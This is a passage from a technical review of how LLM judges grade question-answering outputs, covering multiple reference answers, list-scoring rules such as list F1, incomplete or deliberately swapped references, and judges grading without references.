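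Voting removes most of this risk but can cause a worse problem. The table uses ten references, independent comparisons, and invented error rates of 2% (lenient) and 5% (strict) per comparison.

| | Accept if any comparison succeeds | Accept if at least six succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer accepted | 18% | Under 0.01% |
| Correct answer rejected, ten names for one answer | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
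| Correct answer rejected, ten different answers | 4% | Almost 100% |

A vote across references works well when all the references mean the same thing. When they are different answers, a correct candidate matches only one of them and loses the vote. For example, "Henry VIII" is a correct reply to "Name a monarch of the House of Tudor", but a judge that compares it with each of the five Tudor monarchs should find four mismatches. Many datasets contain both kinds of reference set and don't mark which is which.

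### All references in one prompt

Listing all the acceptable answers in a single prompt requires only one call to the judge. The error rate of this method cannot be calculated from the error rate for one reference, because it also depends on how well the judge reads the list.

The format of the reference list can create confusion. Badshah and Sajjad describe joining the references with commas, which makes "Tulsa, Oklahoma" look like two answers. Thakur and colleagues avoid this by putting each reference on its own line. Their sample prompt lists the same name twice because they don't remove duplicates from the dataset's entries. They state only in their longer prompts that a match with one reference is enough.

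The researchers also tested whether the order of the references matters. Each judge graded the same answers three times with the references in different orders, and the researchers counted how often all three verdicts agreed. The larger judges were consistent. The smaller ones, apart from Mistral 7B, changed their verdicts more often and were more likely to accept an answer if its matching reference came early in the list. For example, Llama 2 7B accepted or rejected "Granite City" as a nickname for Aberdeen depending on the order, although the list contained that exact phrase.

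In another test, every candidate answer was an exact copy of one of the references, but some judges still rejected some of the answers. Checking for an exact match with any reference before calling the judge would prevent this error and take very little computation.

The researchers also submitted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to every question, and Llama 2 70B accepted a significant number of these replies. They suspect, but did not test, that a judge given an irrelevant answer may instead evaluate one of the references, which would look correct.

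### Whether multiple references confuse judges

Badshah and Sajjad developed CLEV, which they first called DAFE, to make judging more reliable without always using three judges. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B grade each answer. If they disagree, GPT-3.5 Turbo gives a third verdict, and the majority decides. The third verdict was needed for 1,318 of 7,500 answers, or about 18%.

CLEV agreed with people least on TriviaQA. Across four systems, its kappa was 0.68 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.91 to 0.97 on AmbigQA. The five individual judges had kappas of 0.30 to 0.76 on TriviaQA and 0.78 to 0.95 on AmbigQA. Badshah and Sajjad attribute the judges' difficulty on TriviaQA partly to its multiple reference answers.

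AmbigQA questions also often have several references, so this alone can't explain the difference. People accepted 84% to 95% of the four systems' answers on TriviaQA, compared with 50% to 72% on AmbigQA, and the imbalance in TriviaQA's labels lowers kappa by itself.

The systems compared on TriviaQA answered the same questions and were graded against the same references. As a judge, Llama 3.1 70B had a kappa of 0.55 on its own answers, 94.7% of which were correct, and 0.76 on Mistral 7B's answers, 83.7% of which were correct. Its strict error was 5.6% for both.

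The published scores and kappas are enough to calculate approximate error rates for every judge. The table combines the four systems' answers, 1,200 per dataset.

| Judge | Strict error, AmbigQA | Strict error, TriviaQA | Lenient error, AmbigQA | Lenient error, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5% | 7% | 3% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 6% | 2% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7% | 6% | 6% | 28% |
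| Mixtral 8x7B | 8% | 7% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 10% | 9% | 38% |

Apart from Mistral 7B, the judges rejected correct answers about equally often on both datasets. If long reference lists had stopped them from recognising correct answers, they should have rejected a clearly larger share on TriviaQA. But all five judges accepted a larger share of wrong answers on TriviaQA, so unbalanced labels are not the whole explanation.

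For Llama 3.1 70B, kappa over all 1,200 answers was 0.91 on AmbigQA and 0.67 on TriviaQA. If Llama had kept its AmbigQA error rates on a dataset with TriviaQA's share of correct answers, kappa would have been about 0.75. The unbalanced labels therefore account for about two thirds of Llama's drop, but only about a quarter of Mistral 7B's.

The higher lenient error could come from multiple references, since a longer list offers more chances for a false match. But the TriviaQA figures are based on only 114 wrong answers, of which Llama 3.1 70B accepted 18. If the human graders mistakenly rejected 1% of the correct answers, about 11 of those 114 were actually correct, and a good judge would have accepted most of them.

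Thakur and colleagues had a much larger sample of wrong TriviaQA answers, about 1,100, and their judges were lenient too. They assume that a judge applies the grading rules correctly with probability P_c, and otherwise guesses "correct" with probability P₊. This gives the two error rates:

lenient error = (1 − P_c) × P₊

strict error = (1 − P_c) × (1 − P₊)

Llama 3.1 70B has an estimated P_c of 0.88 and P₊ of 0.82, which imply a lenient error rate of about 10% and a strict error rate of about 2%. For GPT-4 Turbo, the rates were about 9% and 4%. The leniency on TriviaQA therefore appears in a second experiment with different answers and graders. These judges passed most under-specified answers, so vague answers are at least as plausible a cause of the leniency as long lists.

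Badshah and Sajjad also ran their judges without any references, and the results make the multiple-reference explanation even harder to assess. On AmbigQA, removing the references sharply reduced agreement with people. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own answers, its macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and wrong answers, fell from 0.944 to 0.629. On TriviaQA, its macro-F1 was 0.772 both with and without references, and most of the other results also changed little.

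The judges may have learned the answers to these trivia questions in training and relied on that instead of the references. But references should still have helped a small model like Mistral 7B, which rejected about 12% of the correct answers from Llama 3.1 70B. A fault may also have kept the references from reaching the judges properly. Either way, the references affected the TriviaQA verdicts so little that the verdicts are weak evidence of how judges handle a list of acceptable answers.

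On Mixtral's TriviaQA answers, the paper reports a kappa of 0.90 for a full vote among CLEV's three judges but 0.76 for CLEV itself, which is another reason for caution with the TriviaQA figures. CLEV should give the same verdicts as the full vote, because two judges that agree already form a majority of three. Either some verdicts changed between runs or one of the figures is wrong.

### Correct and incorrect references together

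*SQUARE* (Gabburo, Garg and colleagues, 2023) trains a grader that uses several references at once. The grader, SQuArE, is based on DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than the usual LLM judges. Its input contains the question, the candidate answer and five references, each labelled as correct or incorrect. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the candidate is to be correct, instead of writing a reply.

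Incorrect references can help when the correct reference doesn't cover every acceptable answer. Suppose the question asks which Dwayne Johnson films came out in 2017, and the only reference mentions *Baywatch*. Judged against that reference, the candidates "Baywatch and Jungle Cruise" and "The Fate of the Furious and Baywatch" look equally good. An incorrect reference stating that *Jungle Cruise* came out in 2021 shows that the first candidate is wrong.

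The main test used WQA, a dataset of almost 150,000 questions with about 15 labelled answer sentences each. These existing labels provided both correct and incorrect references. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human labels.

| References given to the trained grader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| One incorrect | 80.0% |
| One correct | 80.9% |
| Five correct | 81.5% |
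| Three, correct and incorrect | 82.1% |
| Five, correct and incorrect | 83.3% |

Five references that mixed correct and incorrect answers were 2.4 points better than one correct reference. Most of the gain came from including incorrect answers, since going from one correct reference to five added only 0.6 points. Three mixed references also did better than five correct ones.

Results on other datasets are less uniform. On generated answers to questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries, accuracy rose from 87.8% with one reference to 89.5% with five, while the correlation with human labels fell slightly, from 0.636 to 0.629. On an internal Amazon dataset, accuracy was 8% above the baseline with one reference and 22% above it with five. The baseline grader was given a reference but not the question.

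On a dataset with one short reference per question, the version of SQuArE trained on WQA was right only 57.2% of the time. Gabburo and colleagues attribute this both to the missing references and to the change from full sentences to short answers. Training SQuArE on that dataset raised accuracy to 90.8%, still with only one reference per question, so the number of references can't have been the main obstacle.

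SQuArE also needs wrong answers to the same question that people have labelled, but most question answering datasets store only correct answers. Researchers could collect wrong answers from earlier systems and add them to an LLM judge's prompt, but the SQuArE results don't show whether a general model would use them as effectively as a model trained to do so.

### Voting over references

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested voting with LLM judges in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. The judges chose the better of two responses to an instruction rather than grading answers for correctness. GPT-4o wrote the references, which were complete example responses. Voting suits this task because a good response can be compared with every example without having to match any of them.

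The figures below are averages for 11 open-weight judges on four datasets. They show how often the judges chose the same response as people.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| No reference | 73.3% |
| One reference | 78.2% |
| Vote over several references | 78.9% |

The vote added 0.7 points to the one-reference result, mostly from gains on two of the four datasets. With a simpler prompt, in which the judge picks the response more similar to the reference, voting raised agreement from 77.0% to 77.9%. These gains are small compared with the uncertainty in the results. Shi and colleagues report a 95% interval of about ±1.5 points around the main one-reference method's average on a slightly larger group of datasets.

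In both this study and the SQuArE experiment, the first correct reference helped much more than later ones. It added 4.9 points for the preference judges and 1.9 points for the trained grader, and further correct references added less than one point in each case. This may not hold for short factual questions with several different answers, where a second reference can be the only one that matches a correct candidate.

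## Questions that call for a list of answers

When a question requires a list, the grader has to check the candidate's answer for omissions as well as errors. A scoring rule that suits questions where any one of several reference answers is acceptable can therefore give a badly wrong score.

### Choosing a scoring rule

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) collects 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items. One question is which of Dua Lipa's works were nominated for the MTV Video Music Award for Best Choreography from 2017 to 2024, and in which years. The reference answer has four items: "IDGAF" (2018), "Physical" (2020), "Dance the Night" (2023) and "Houdini" (2024). One model gave only "IDGAF" and "Houdini", with the right years.

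The table scores this answer and three invented variations under five rules.

| Rule | Two right | Two right, one wrong | All four right | All four right, one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one item is correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No item is wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| List F1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.89 |
| No reference is missing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing is missing and nothing is wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

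List F1 works like token F1 but counts whole items instead of words. Precision is the share of the candidate's items that match a reference, and recall is the share of reference items that the candidate matches. The model's answer has a precision of 2/2 and a recall of 2/4, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A wrong third item would lower precision to 2/3 and F1 to 0.57.

The question asks for all the nominations, so the first two rules give the two-item answer too much credit. F1 gives it partial credit, and the strictest rule suits cases where an incomplete list is useless. If the question were instead "Name a Dua Lipa song that was nominated", either of the first two rules would work, though the first would also give full credit for a list of every song she has released.

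F1 can also give the same score to different kinds of answers. A candidate with two of the four correct items and no errors scores 0.67, and so does one with all four and four wrong items. Reporting precision and recall distinguishes the two. Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 18 list questions with more than 500 answers each in *MONACO*, a benchmark of questions that draw on many documents. Its precision was 80.8% and its recall was 2.5%. A grading rule that ignores missing items would not have counted almost all of that failure.

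A published average F1 can differ from the F1 calculated from average precision and average recall, because researchers usually calculate F1 for each question and then take the mean. In the main *MONACO* test, OpenAI's o3 had an average precision of 68.1%, an average recall of 59.5% and an average F1 of 61.2%. Calculating F1 from the average precision and recall would give 63.5%.

### From a list to a score

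A grader needs four steps to calculate list precision and recall:

1. Split the candidate answer into items.
2. Match each item to a reference and decide whether the two agree.
3. Remove duplicates.
4. Count the matched items, the candidate's items and the references.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran do most of the grading with ordinary code and use an LLM judge only to decide whether two items match. Wolfson and colleagues use a single prompt to have the judge do the whole task: count the unique answers in the response and list those that also appear in the reference.

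*ListQA* tells systems to number their items and uses a program to extract the numbered entries. Information elsewhere in the response earns no credit. For example, one model listed three undefeated college basketball teams with their years and records, then explained in a sentence below the list how each team's tournament ended. The question had asked for those results, but the grader treated them as missing. The program's search pattern also lets the last item run to the end of the response, so that item could include a closing remark.

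Commas are also unreliable separators. One example answer in the *MONACO* prompts includes "Minister of Agriculture, Food Sovereignty and Forests", a single office that a program splitting at commas would turn into two.

How an answer is split into items also affects how much one mistake lowers the score. *ListQA* treats each pair of year and song as a single item, so the right song with the wrong year earns nothing. A looser measure in the same paper checks the year and the song separately and would give half credit.

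The *ListQA* program measures the word overlap (ROUGE-1) between every candidate item and every reference, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap. The judge grades only these pairs, so comparing ten candidate items with ten references takes at most ten calls rather than 100. People checked 3,313 of these pairs and found 3,303 correct.

The method can miss an alias that has no words in common with the reference answer. In the paper's worked example, an item that shares no word with any reference counts as wrong without reaching the judge. "Burma" would presumably fail against "Myanmar" for this reason. Such cases seem to be rare in this dataset, since matching by meaning instead of by words changed the average scores of two models by less than 0.2 points.

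If a candidate lists the same answer twice, as "New England Patriots" and "NE Patriots", one-to-one pairing credits only one of them and counts the other as wrong unless the program removes it first. The *MONACO* prompt tells the judge to count unique answers but doesn't tell it to remove duplicates from the list of matches. A judge that lists both names as matches but counts them as one answer would produce a precision above 1.

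A language model may miscount the items in a response, whereas code counts them reliably. If 30 of a response's 40 items are correct but the judge counts only 36 items in total, the calculated precision is 0.83 instead of 0.75.

Some questions in *MONACO* have a number as the answer, and for these the judge calculates a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − |reference − answer| / (the larger of the two)

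An answer of 15 earns 0.83 when the reference is 18. This scoring is reasonable for a count or a percentage, but if the judge applied it to a year, "1950" would earn 0.975 against a reference of "2000". Wolfson and colleagues acknowledge that their judge, GPT-4.1, can make mistakes in both directions, but they do not report how often it agrees with people.

### Agreement with people on single items

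Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked their judge, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, against human graders, who labelled 3,313 items from 571 answers by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen 3.5 model. F1 scores based on the judge's verdicts correlated at 0.965 with those based on the human labels, and were on average 1 to 3 points lower for each of the three models.

The table compares the judge with a simpler grader that accepts a pair if its word overlap is at least 0.5. The agreement and kappa figures are from the paper. The error rates are rough estimates based on those figures and the assumption that the judge accepted about 7% fewer items than people did, which is consistent with its lower F1 scores.

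| Grader | Agreement with people | Kappa | Strict error (estimate) | Lenient error (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 92.8% | 0.79 | 19% | 4% |
| Word overlap | 89.3% | 0.74 | 4% | 13% |

The judge's agreement with people is only 3.5 points higher than the other grader's, and the two make opposite mistakes. The judge seems to reject almost a fifth of the correct items. This is hard to see from the correlation of 0.965 because people accepted only about 23% of the items, so a grader that rejected everything would have agreed with them on about 77%.

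Word overlap is too lenient because an item with one wrong detail still shares most of its words with the reference. This matters most for lists whose items have several parts, such as a stadium with its city, capacity and home team. On these lists, Claude Opus 4.7 had an F1 of 40.5% by word overlap and 24.6% by the judge's verdicts. On plain lists of names, the two scores were 39.6% and 42.1%.

The judge may be too strict in some cases because the examples in its prompt conflict on how to treat extra detail. One example has the judge accept "Malia Obama" with her date of birth, although the reference gives only her name. Another has it reject "New England Patriots" with the right years because the candidate answer adds statistics, such as Super Bowl wins, that the judge cannot check against the reference. A system that adds true details could therefore lose credit for correct items.

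Running the judge five times on the same answers changed a model's average score by less than 0.2 points, but 10% to 14% of individual answers received a different score in at least one of the five runs.

### Order and number

*ReCoQA* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, to grade whole answers to Chinese questions about property, and describes two kinds of mistake. One question asked which housing developments in Hangzhou met certain conditions on price, distance and travel time. The judge marked an answer wrong that named all three correct developments in reverse order. Another question asked how many shopping centres were within two kilometres of a building. The reference answer was 18, but the judge accepted an answer that listed shopping centres without giving a number.

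Zhang and colleagues conclude that exact match is the more reliable measure for their benchmark, whose answers come from databases and map services. They do not say how often the judge made mistakes. The accuracy scores it gave four systems differed from the exact-match scores by at most 0.31 percentage points, or about nine questions in a test set of roughly 2,900. Mistakes in opposite directions may have cancelled out, so the small difference doesn't show that the judge was right on nearly every question.

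Telling a judge to ignore order would fix the first mistake but cause others. Another *ReCoQA* question asks for the distances from a housing development to three named shopping centres. The reference answer is 1.34, 1.17 and 2.16 kilometres. A system gave the same numbers but swapped the first two, assigning them to the wrong centres. Unless the dataset specifies whether order matters, the judge has to infer it from the question.

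In *ListQA*, annotators marked the questions whose answers must be in a particular order, about 15% of the total. For these, a second score, ordered F1, pairs items by position instead of by word overlap. When asked for the first four winners of a video game award, a model named all four but swapped the first two, so its ordinary F1 was 1.0 and its ordered F1 was 0.5.

Pairing by position penalizes omissions heavily. If a candidate answer leaves out the first of four winners and gives the other three in the right order, every item is one place too early and the ordered score is 0, although the ordinary F1 is 0.86. Checking whether the matched items appear in the right relative order would avoid this.

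### A separate prompt for each kind of question

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) studied ways to measure a language model's uncertainty. They wrote 539 questions with one correct answer, 539 with several, and 539 that were ambiguous. They gave the judge, GPT-5, a different prompt for each kind.

| Kind of question | What the judge accepts | Agreement with a human |
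|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The reference answer, with no conflicting answer beside it | 98.0% |
| Several correct answers | Any answer whose items are all in the reference set | 99.3% |
| Ambiguous | A request for clarification, a remark that the question is unclear, or a refusal | 100% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 150 answers of each kind, with three, one and no disagreements. The systems had to answer in one short sentence, which makes grading easier. The 100% figure is also weak evidence of the judge's accuracy, because the five systems asked for clarification on between 0% and 3.5% of the ambiguous questions. A judge that always replied "answered" would have agreed with the human almost every time.

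The judge prompt for questions with several correct answers accepts incomplete lists. This suits the study because the researchers had rewritten the questions to ask for one item. For example, "What were the names of the two main factions in the English Civil War?" became "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." "The Royalists" fully answers the new question but only half of the original. A judge using this prompt would give it full credit in both cases, so the prompt's 99.3% agreement applies only to the rewritten questions.

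### When the reference list is incomplete

Precision treats any item missing from the reference as wrong, so a more complete answer can score lower than a less complete one. Suppose five films fit a question but the reference lists only four. An answer that names all five gets a precision of 4/5 and an F1 of 0.89, while one that names only the four listed films gets 1 on both.

Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, found problems with the reference answers to a set of 100 questions about groups of things, such as "Action comedy films from Taiwan or comedy films about martial arts from China". The original references came from Wikipedia's category labels, and human raters had checked them. Some apparent precision errors were correct answers that the references lacked. Some apparent recall errors occurred because the systems left out listed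 answers that had little evidence to support them.

The researchers collected every answer from the old references and the systems they tested, and checked each against the documents, the full Wikipedia articles and other websites. They labelled each answer as a match, not a match or debatable, and removed the debatable ones from both the references and the candidates before scoring. They estimate that a third or more of the errors in an earlier study of these questions came from references that were wrong or debatable.

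This estimate covers more than missing references, and the comparison behind it may not measure those at all. The earlier study counted an answer as correct if it included every reference, and ignored extra items. The two basic methods scored 0.28 and 0.35 in that study, and 0.50 and 0.55 under the same rule with the revised references. Adding references can only make the rule harder to satisfy, so the increase must have come from removing bad references or from other changes to the test, such as merging passages from the same Wikipedia page. The false precision errors that Scales and colleagues describe are real, but these scores don't show how common they were.

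The revised lists may still lack correct answers that a later system could find, because the researchers checked only answers that were in the old references or that one of their systems had proposed. The reference lists in *ListQA* may also be incomplete. An audit of 481 of its questions found errors in only 1.7%, but the auditors compared each reference with the Wikipedia table it came from, so they could not detect items missing from the table.

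### Long answers that cover several readings

A complete answer to an ambiguous question may be a paragraph that covers each interpretation of the question. The interpretations form a required list, but the paragraph has no numbered items for a program to extract. A judge can break the paragraph into separate claims or assess it as a whole.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared these approaches on 200 questions from ASQA, a dataset of long answers to ambiguous questions. Each question had one complete candidate answer, copied word for word from the reference, and one partial answer that covered about half the question's possible meanings. The judges labelled each candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported by the reference. All the judges recognised nearly all the exact copies, so the partial answers are the better test.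 The table shows how often three judges labelled the partial answers correctly.

| What the judge does | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each claim in the candidate against the reference | 55.5% | 16.0% | 12.5% |
| Assesses the whole answer | 70.0% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Checks whether the candidate covers each claim in the reference | 95.0% | 87.0% | 74.5% |
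| Does both claim checks in one reply | 80.0% | 61.0% | 52.0% |

Checking the candidate's claims works badly for list questions because every claim in a partial answer can be true. The judge finds omissions only by going through the reference, which used 28% to 29% more tokens than assessing the answer as a whole. Combining both checks in one reply used even more tokens and gave worse results than checking against the reference alone.

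The prompt for grading whole answers mentioned completeness and the prompt for checking the candidate's claims did not, which could also have affected the comparison. Zhang tried other versions on a smaller sample, including a claim-checking prompt that asked for completeness, but grading the whole answer was still more accurate.

These results seem to conflict with *ListQA*, which found that verdicts on whole lists matched human judgments poorly and therefore split answers into items. But its program also splits the reference answer and counts each unmatched reference item against recall. Splitting only the candidate answer measures precision and leaves recall to the judge's general impression.

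Judges notice omissions much more easily in a plain list. Zhang ran the same test on questions from *QAMPARI*, with half of the reference list as the partial answer. When assessing the whole answer, every judge labelled more than 99% of the candidates correctly, compared with 70% to 85% on ASQA. But half a list is a large omission, and a judge might well overlook one missing name out of thirteen.

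The ASQA labels are also based on the assumption that a complete answer must cover everything in the reference. When a language model wrote its own ASQA answers, the judges that checked the reference claim by claim marked most of the answers meant to be complete as incomplete. No one had verified that those answers were complete, so some of these verdicts may be right. But ASQA references are paragraphs, and an answer can cover every reading of the question without repeating every detail in the reference.

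A small set of human labels in Zhang's study gives a similar result. One author labelled 60 candidates by hand, less strictly than the automatic labelling. For every judge, checking the candidate's claims agreed with these labels slightly more often than assessing the whole answer did. A list of the required readings, without the background detail, would let a judge check for omissions without penalising an answer for being shorter than the reference.

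## When the reference is incomplete or contradicts the judge

An LLM judge can use what it learned in training as well as the references in its prompt, whereas a scoring formula has only the references. This knowledge helps the judge recognise correct answers that the references leave out, but it can also lead the judge to overrule a reference it should follow.

One EVOUNA question asks for the largest city in Ohio. The reference answer is Cleveland, but Columbus is now larger. The table shows what each source implies for this case and others.

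| Situation | Example | The reference implies | The judge's knowledge implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Reference "Columbus", answer "Columbus" | Accept | Accept |
| Conflict, answer fits the judge's belief | Reference "Cleveland", answer "Columbus" | Reject | Accept |
| Conflict, answer matches the reference | Reference "Cleveland", answer "Cleveland" | Accept | Reject |
| Incomplete references | A list of government monopolies without the US Postal Service, answer "US Postal Service" | Nothing definite | Accept |
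| The judge doesn't know | A median calculated from hundreds of experiments | Accept or reject | A guess |

Which verdict counts as the error in a conflict depends on whether the human labels record agreement with the reference or factual correctness.

Such conflicts also occur with ambiguous questions. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" In the dataset, the intended meaning was who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The system answered a more obvious reading, about the two characters, and the judge ignored the reference and accepted the answer.

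### Swapped references

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created conflicts between the reference and the judge by replacing each reference with a wrong one. They used 1,000 questions each from the open version of Natural Questions, PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time.

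A random swap replaced the reference with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, "Joyce John II" replaced "Gianluigi Buffon" as the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as "Jens Lehmann". The researchers kept only swaps that contradicted what the judges had learned in training.

GPT-4o wrote one full-sentence answer to fit each reference, and people checked the answers. Each judge graded both answers against both references. If the reference is "Joyce John II", the judge should accept the answer that names him and reject the one that names Buffon. The prompt was a widely used OpenAI template with an instruction to compare the answer with the "gold target", but no instruction for the judge to set its own knowledge aside.

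The table gives error rates on Natural Questions for seven of the 13 judges, measured against the swapped reference. A judge makes a strict error when it rejects the answer that matches that reference, and a lenient error when it accepts the originally correct answer.

| Judge | Strict, random swap | Lenient, random swap | Strict, plausible swap | Lenient, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 8% | 29% | 3% |
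| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 8% | 19% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 26% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 25% | 35% | 1% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 49% | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking version | 2% | 16% | 1% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 7% | Under 1% | 3% |

With the original references, GPT-4o rejected about 5% of matching answers. After a random swap of the references, it rejected 73%, and 86% on SciQ, even though each answer repeated the reference. Qwen 2.5 72B more often made the other mistake of accepting the true answer when it contradicted the reference.

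Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no less vulnerable, which fits some comparisons within a model family. On the random swaps above, accuracy fell by 30 points for the 32B version of Qwen 2.5 and by 24 for the 7B version. But GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and the thinking version of Qwen 3 30B, which reasons before it answers, lost 7 points while the ordinary version lost 29. A judge can therefore learn to follow a reference that contradicts its own knowledge. Reasoning training alone doesn't guarantee this, because the thinking version of the 4B model still lost 40 points on SciQ.

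Three further tests suggest that the judges' beliefs cause the problem. A judge's accuracy barely changed when the new reference was its own wrong answer to the question. Accuracy fell further when the new reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. It fell less on questions about fast-changing facts, about which a judge probably has weaker beliefs.

Random swaps produce references so odd that a person might mistake them for data errors. Lee and colleagues defend the design by arguing that a judge's task is to apply the reference it receives, however unlikely. Wrong references in real datasets are usually outdated or slightly inaccurate, so the plausible swaps better reflect ordinary use. On those swaps, the open-weight judges in the table rejected few answers that matched the reference; they mostly erred by accepting answers that contradicted it.

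### Prompting a judge to follow the reference

Lee and colleagues tried four other prompts with GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points its accuracy lost when the reference changed.

| Prompt | Natural Questions, random | SciQ, random | Natural Questions, plausible | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 13.0 | 22.0 |
| "Use only the reference" | 22.5 | 34.1 | 11.2 | 20.2 |
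| Worked examples with swapped references | 33.3 | 49.2 | 15.6 | 26.6 |
| Chain of thought | 40.3 | 66.2 | 8.1 | 17.8 |
| Chain of thought with a majority vote | 42.7 | 65.4 | 7.1 | 11.8 |

Directly telling the judge to ignore outside knowledge helped in every case, but a large drop remained. Chain of thought helped with plausible swaps but worsened results for random swaps on three of the four datasets, all but PopQA.

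The researchers read 50 of the reasoning texts where chain of thought had changed a correct verdict on a random swap to a wrong one. In all 50, the judge explicitly overrode the reference. For the question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, both the reference and the candidate answer were "Bing Russell". The judge wrote that the reference was incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan, and it rejected the candidate.

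### Judges that cannot answer the question themselves

A judge without a reference must use its own knowledge, which is least reliable on hard questions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had six language models answer 200 questions, 160 about business and finance and 40 about mathematics and reasoning. Three annotators graded each response, and the researchers kept the 1,036 responses with a clear verdict.

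Five of the models then judged the responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference that a person had written or corrected. These models had also answered the questions themselves, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judges and the annotators.

| Judge | Judge was right: no reference | Own answer | Human reference | Judge was wrong: no reference | Own answer | Human reference |
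|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Without a reference, four of the five judges agreed with people much less on questions the judges got wrong themselves. Part of that gap could arise because kappa depends on the share of correct responses, which is probably lower for the harder questions. Comparing references avoids this problem because it uses the same responses. On questions the judge got wrong, a human reference raised kappa by between 0.33 and 0.51.

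Krumdick and colleagues also report that a weak judge with a good reference can beat a strong judge that relies on its own answers. When grading single responses, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references had a kappa of 0.63 over all questions, against 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own. When choosing the more correct of two responses, GPT-4o did better, with a kappa of 0.64 against 0.56 for Qwen.

A judge's own answer is a risky substitute for a reference. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges graded better with their own answer as the reference when it was right, and worse when it was wrong. Published references can also come from a model and contain its mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of 40 GPT-4 references in MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

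They also tested references that a person had edited to be wrong. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong references. The judges mostly followed the wrong references and rejected correct responses. In the swapped-reference study, by contrast, many judges did not follow the swapped references.

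The two results are compatible. The prompt in *No Free Labels* states that the reference is always correct, and the judges probably had weaker beliefs about accounting problems than about trivia. Even so, GPT-4o sometimes overruled the reference. For example, when one wrong reference swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted the correct response.

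### Too generous or too strict without a reference

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages. Without a reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and most of the changes were improvements when checked against a sample of human labels.

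Newer and larger judges can make the opposite mistake. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. A program calculated the reference answers from 45,441 device records, so the labels did not depend on human opinion. Six systems produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Besides the question and answer, the judges saw either the reference and its tolerance for rounding, up to eight retrieved passages (plus database queries and results for one system), or nothing else.

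| Judge | Information | Strict error | Lenient error | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference | 2.3% | 0.1% | 0.98 |
| | Retrieved material | 33.2% | 8.9% | 0.58 |
| | Neither | 30.7% | 11.1% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference | 16.6% | 10.3% | 0.67 |
| | Retrieved material | 40.9% | 30.1% | 0.23 |
| | Neither | 41.1% | 45.7% | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference | 7.3% | 17.0% | 0.62 |
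| | Retrieved material | 44.5% | 25.6% | 0.25 |
| | Neither | 22.4% | 58.0% | 0.11 |

Without a reference, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected almost a third of correct answers, while the small judges accepted about half of the wrong ones. The passages hardly helped Claude because many questions asked for medians, counts or trends across dozens or hundreds of papers.

Claude was sometimes lenient. Without a reference, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from one system that got its answers by querying the database. When Claude could see the queries and their results, it accepted 26.0%, because some errors were visible there, such as a mean in place of a median. With the reference, it accepted 0.8%.

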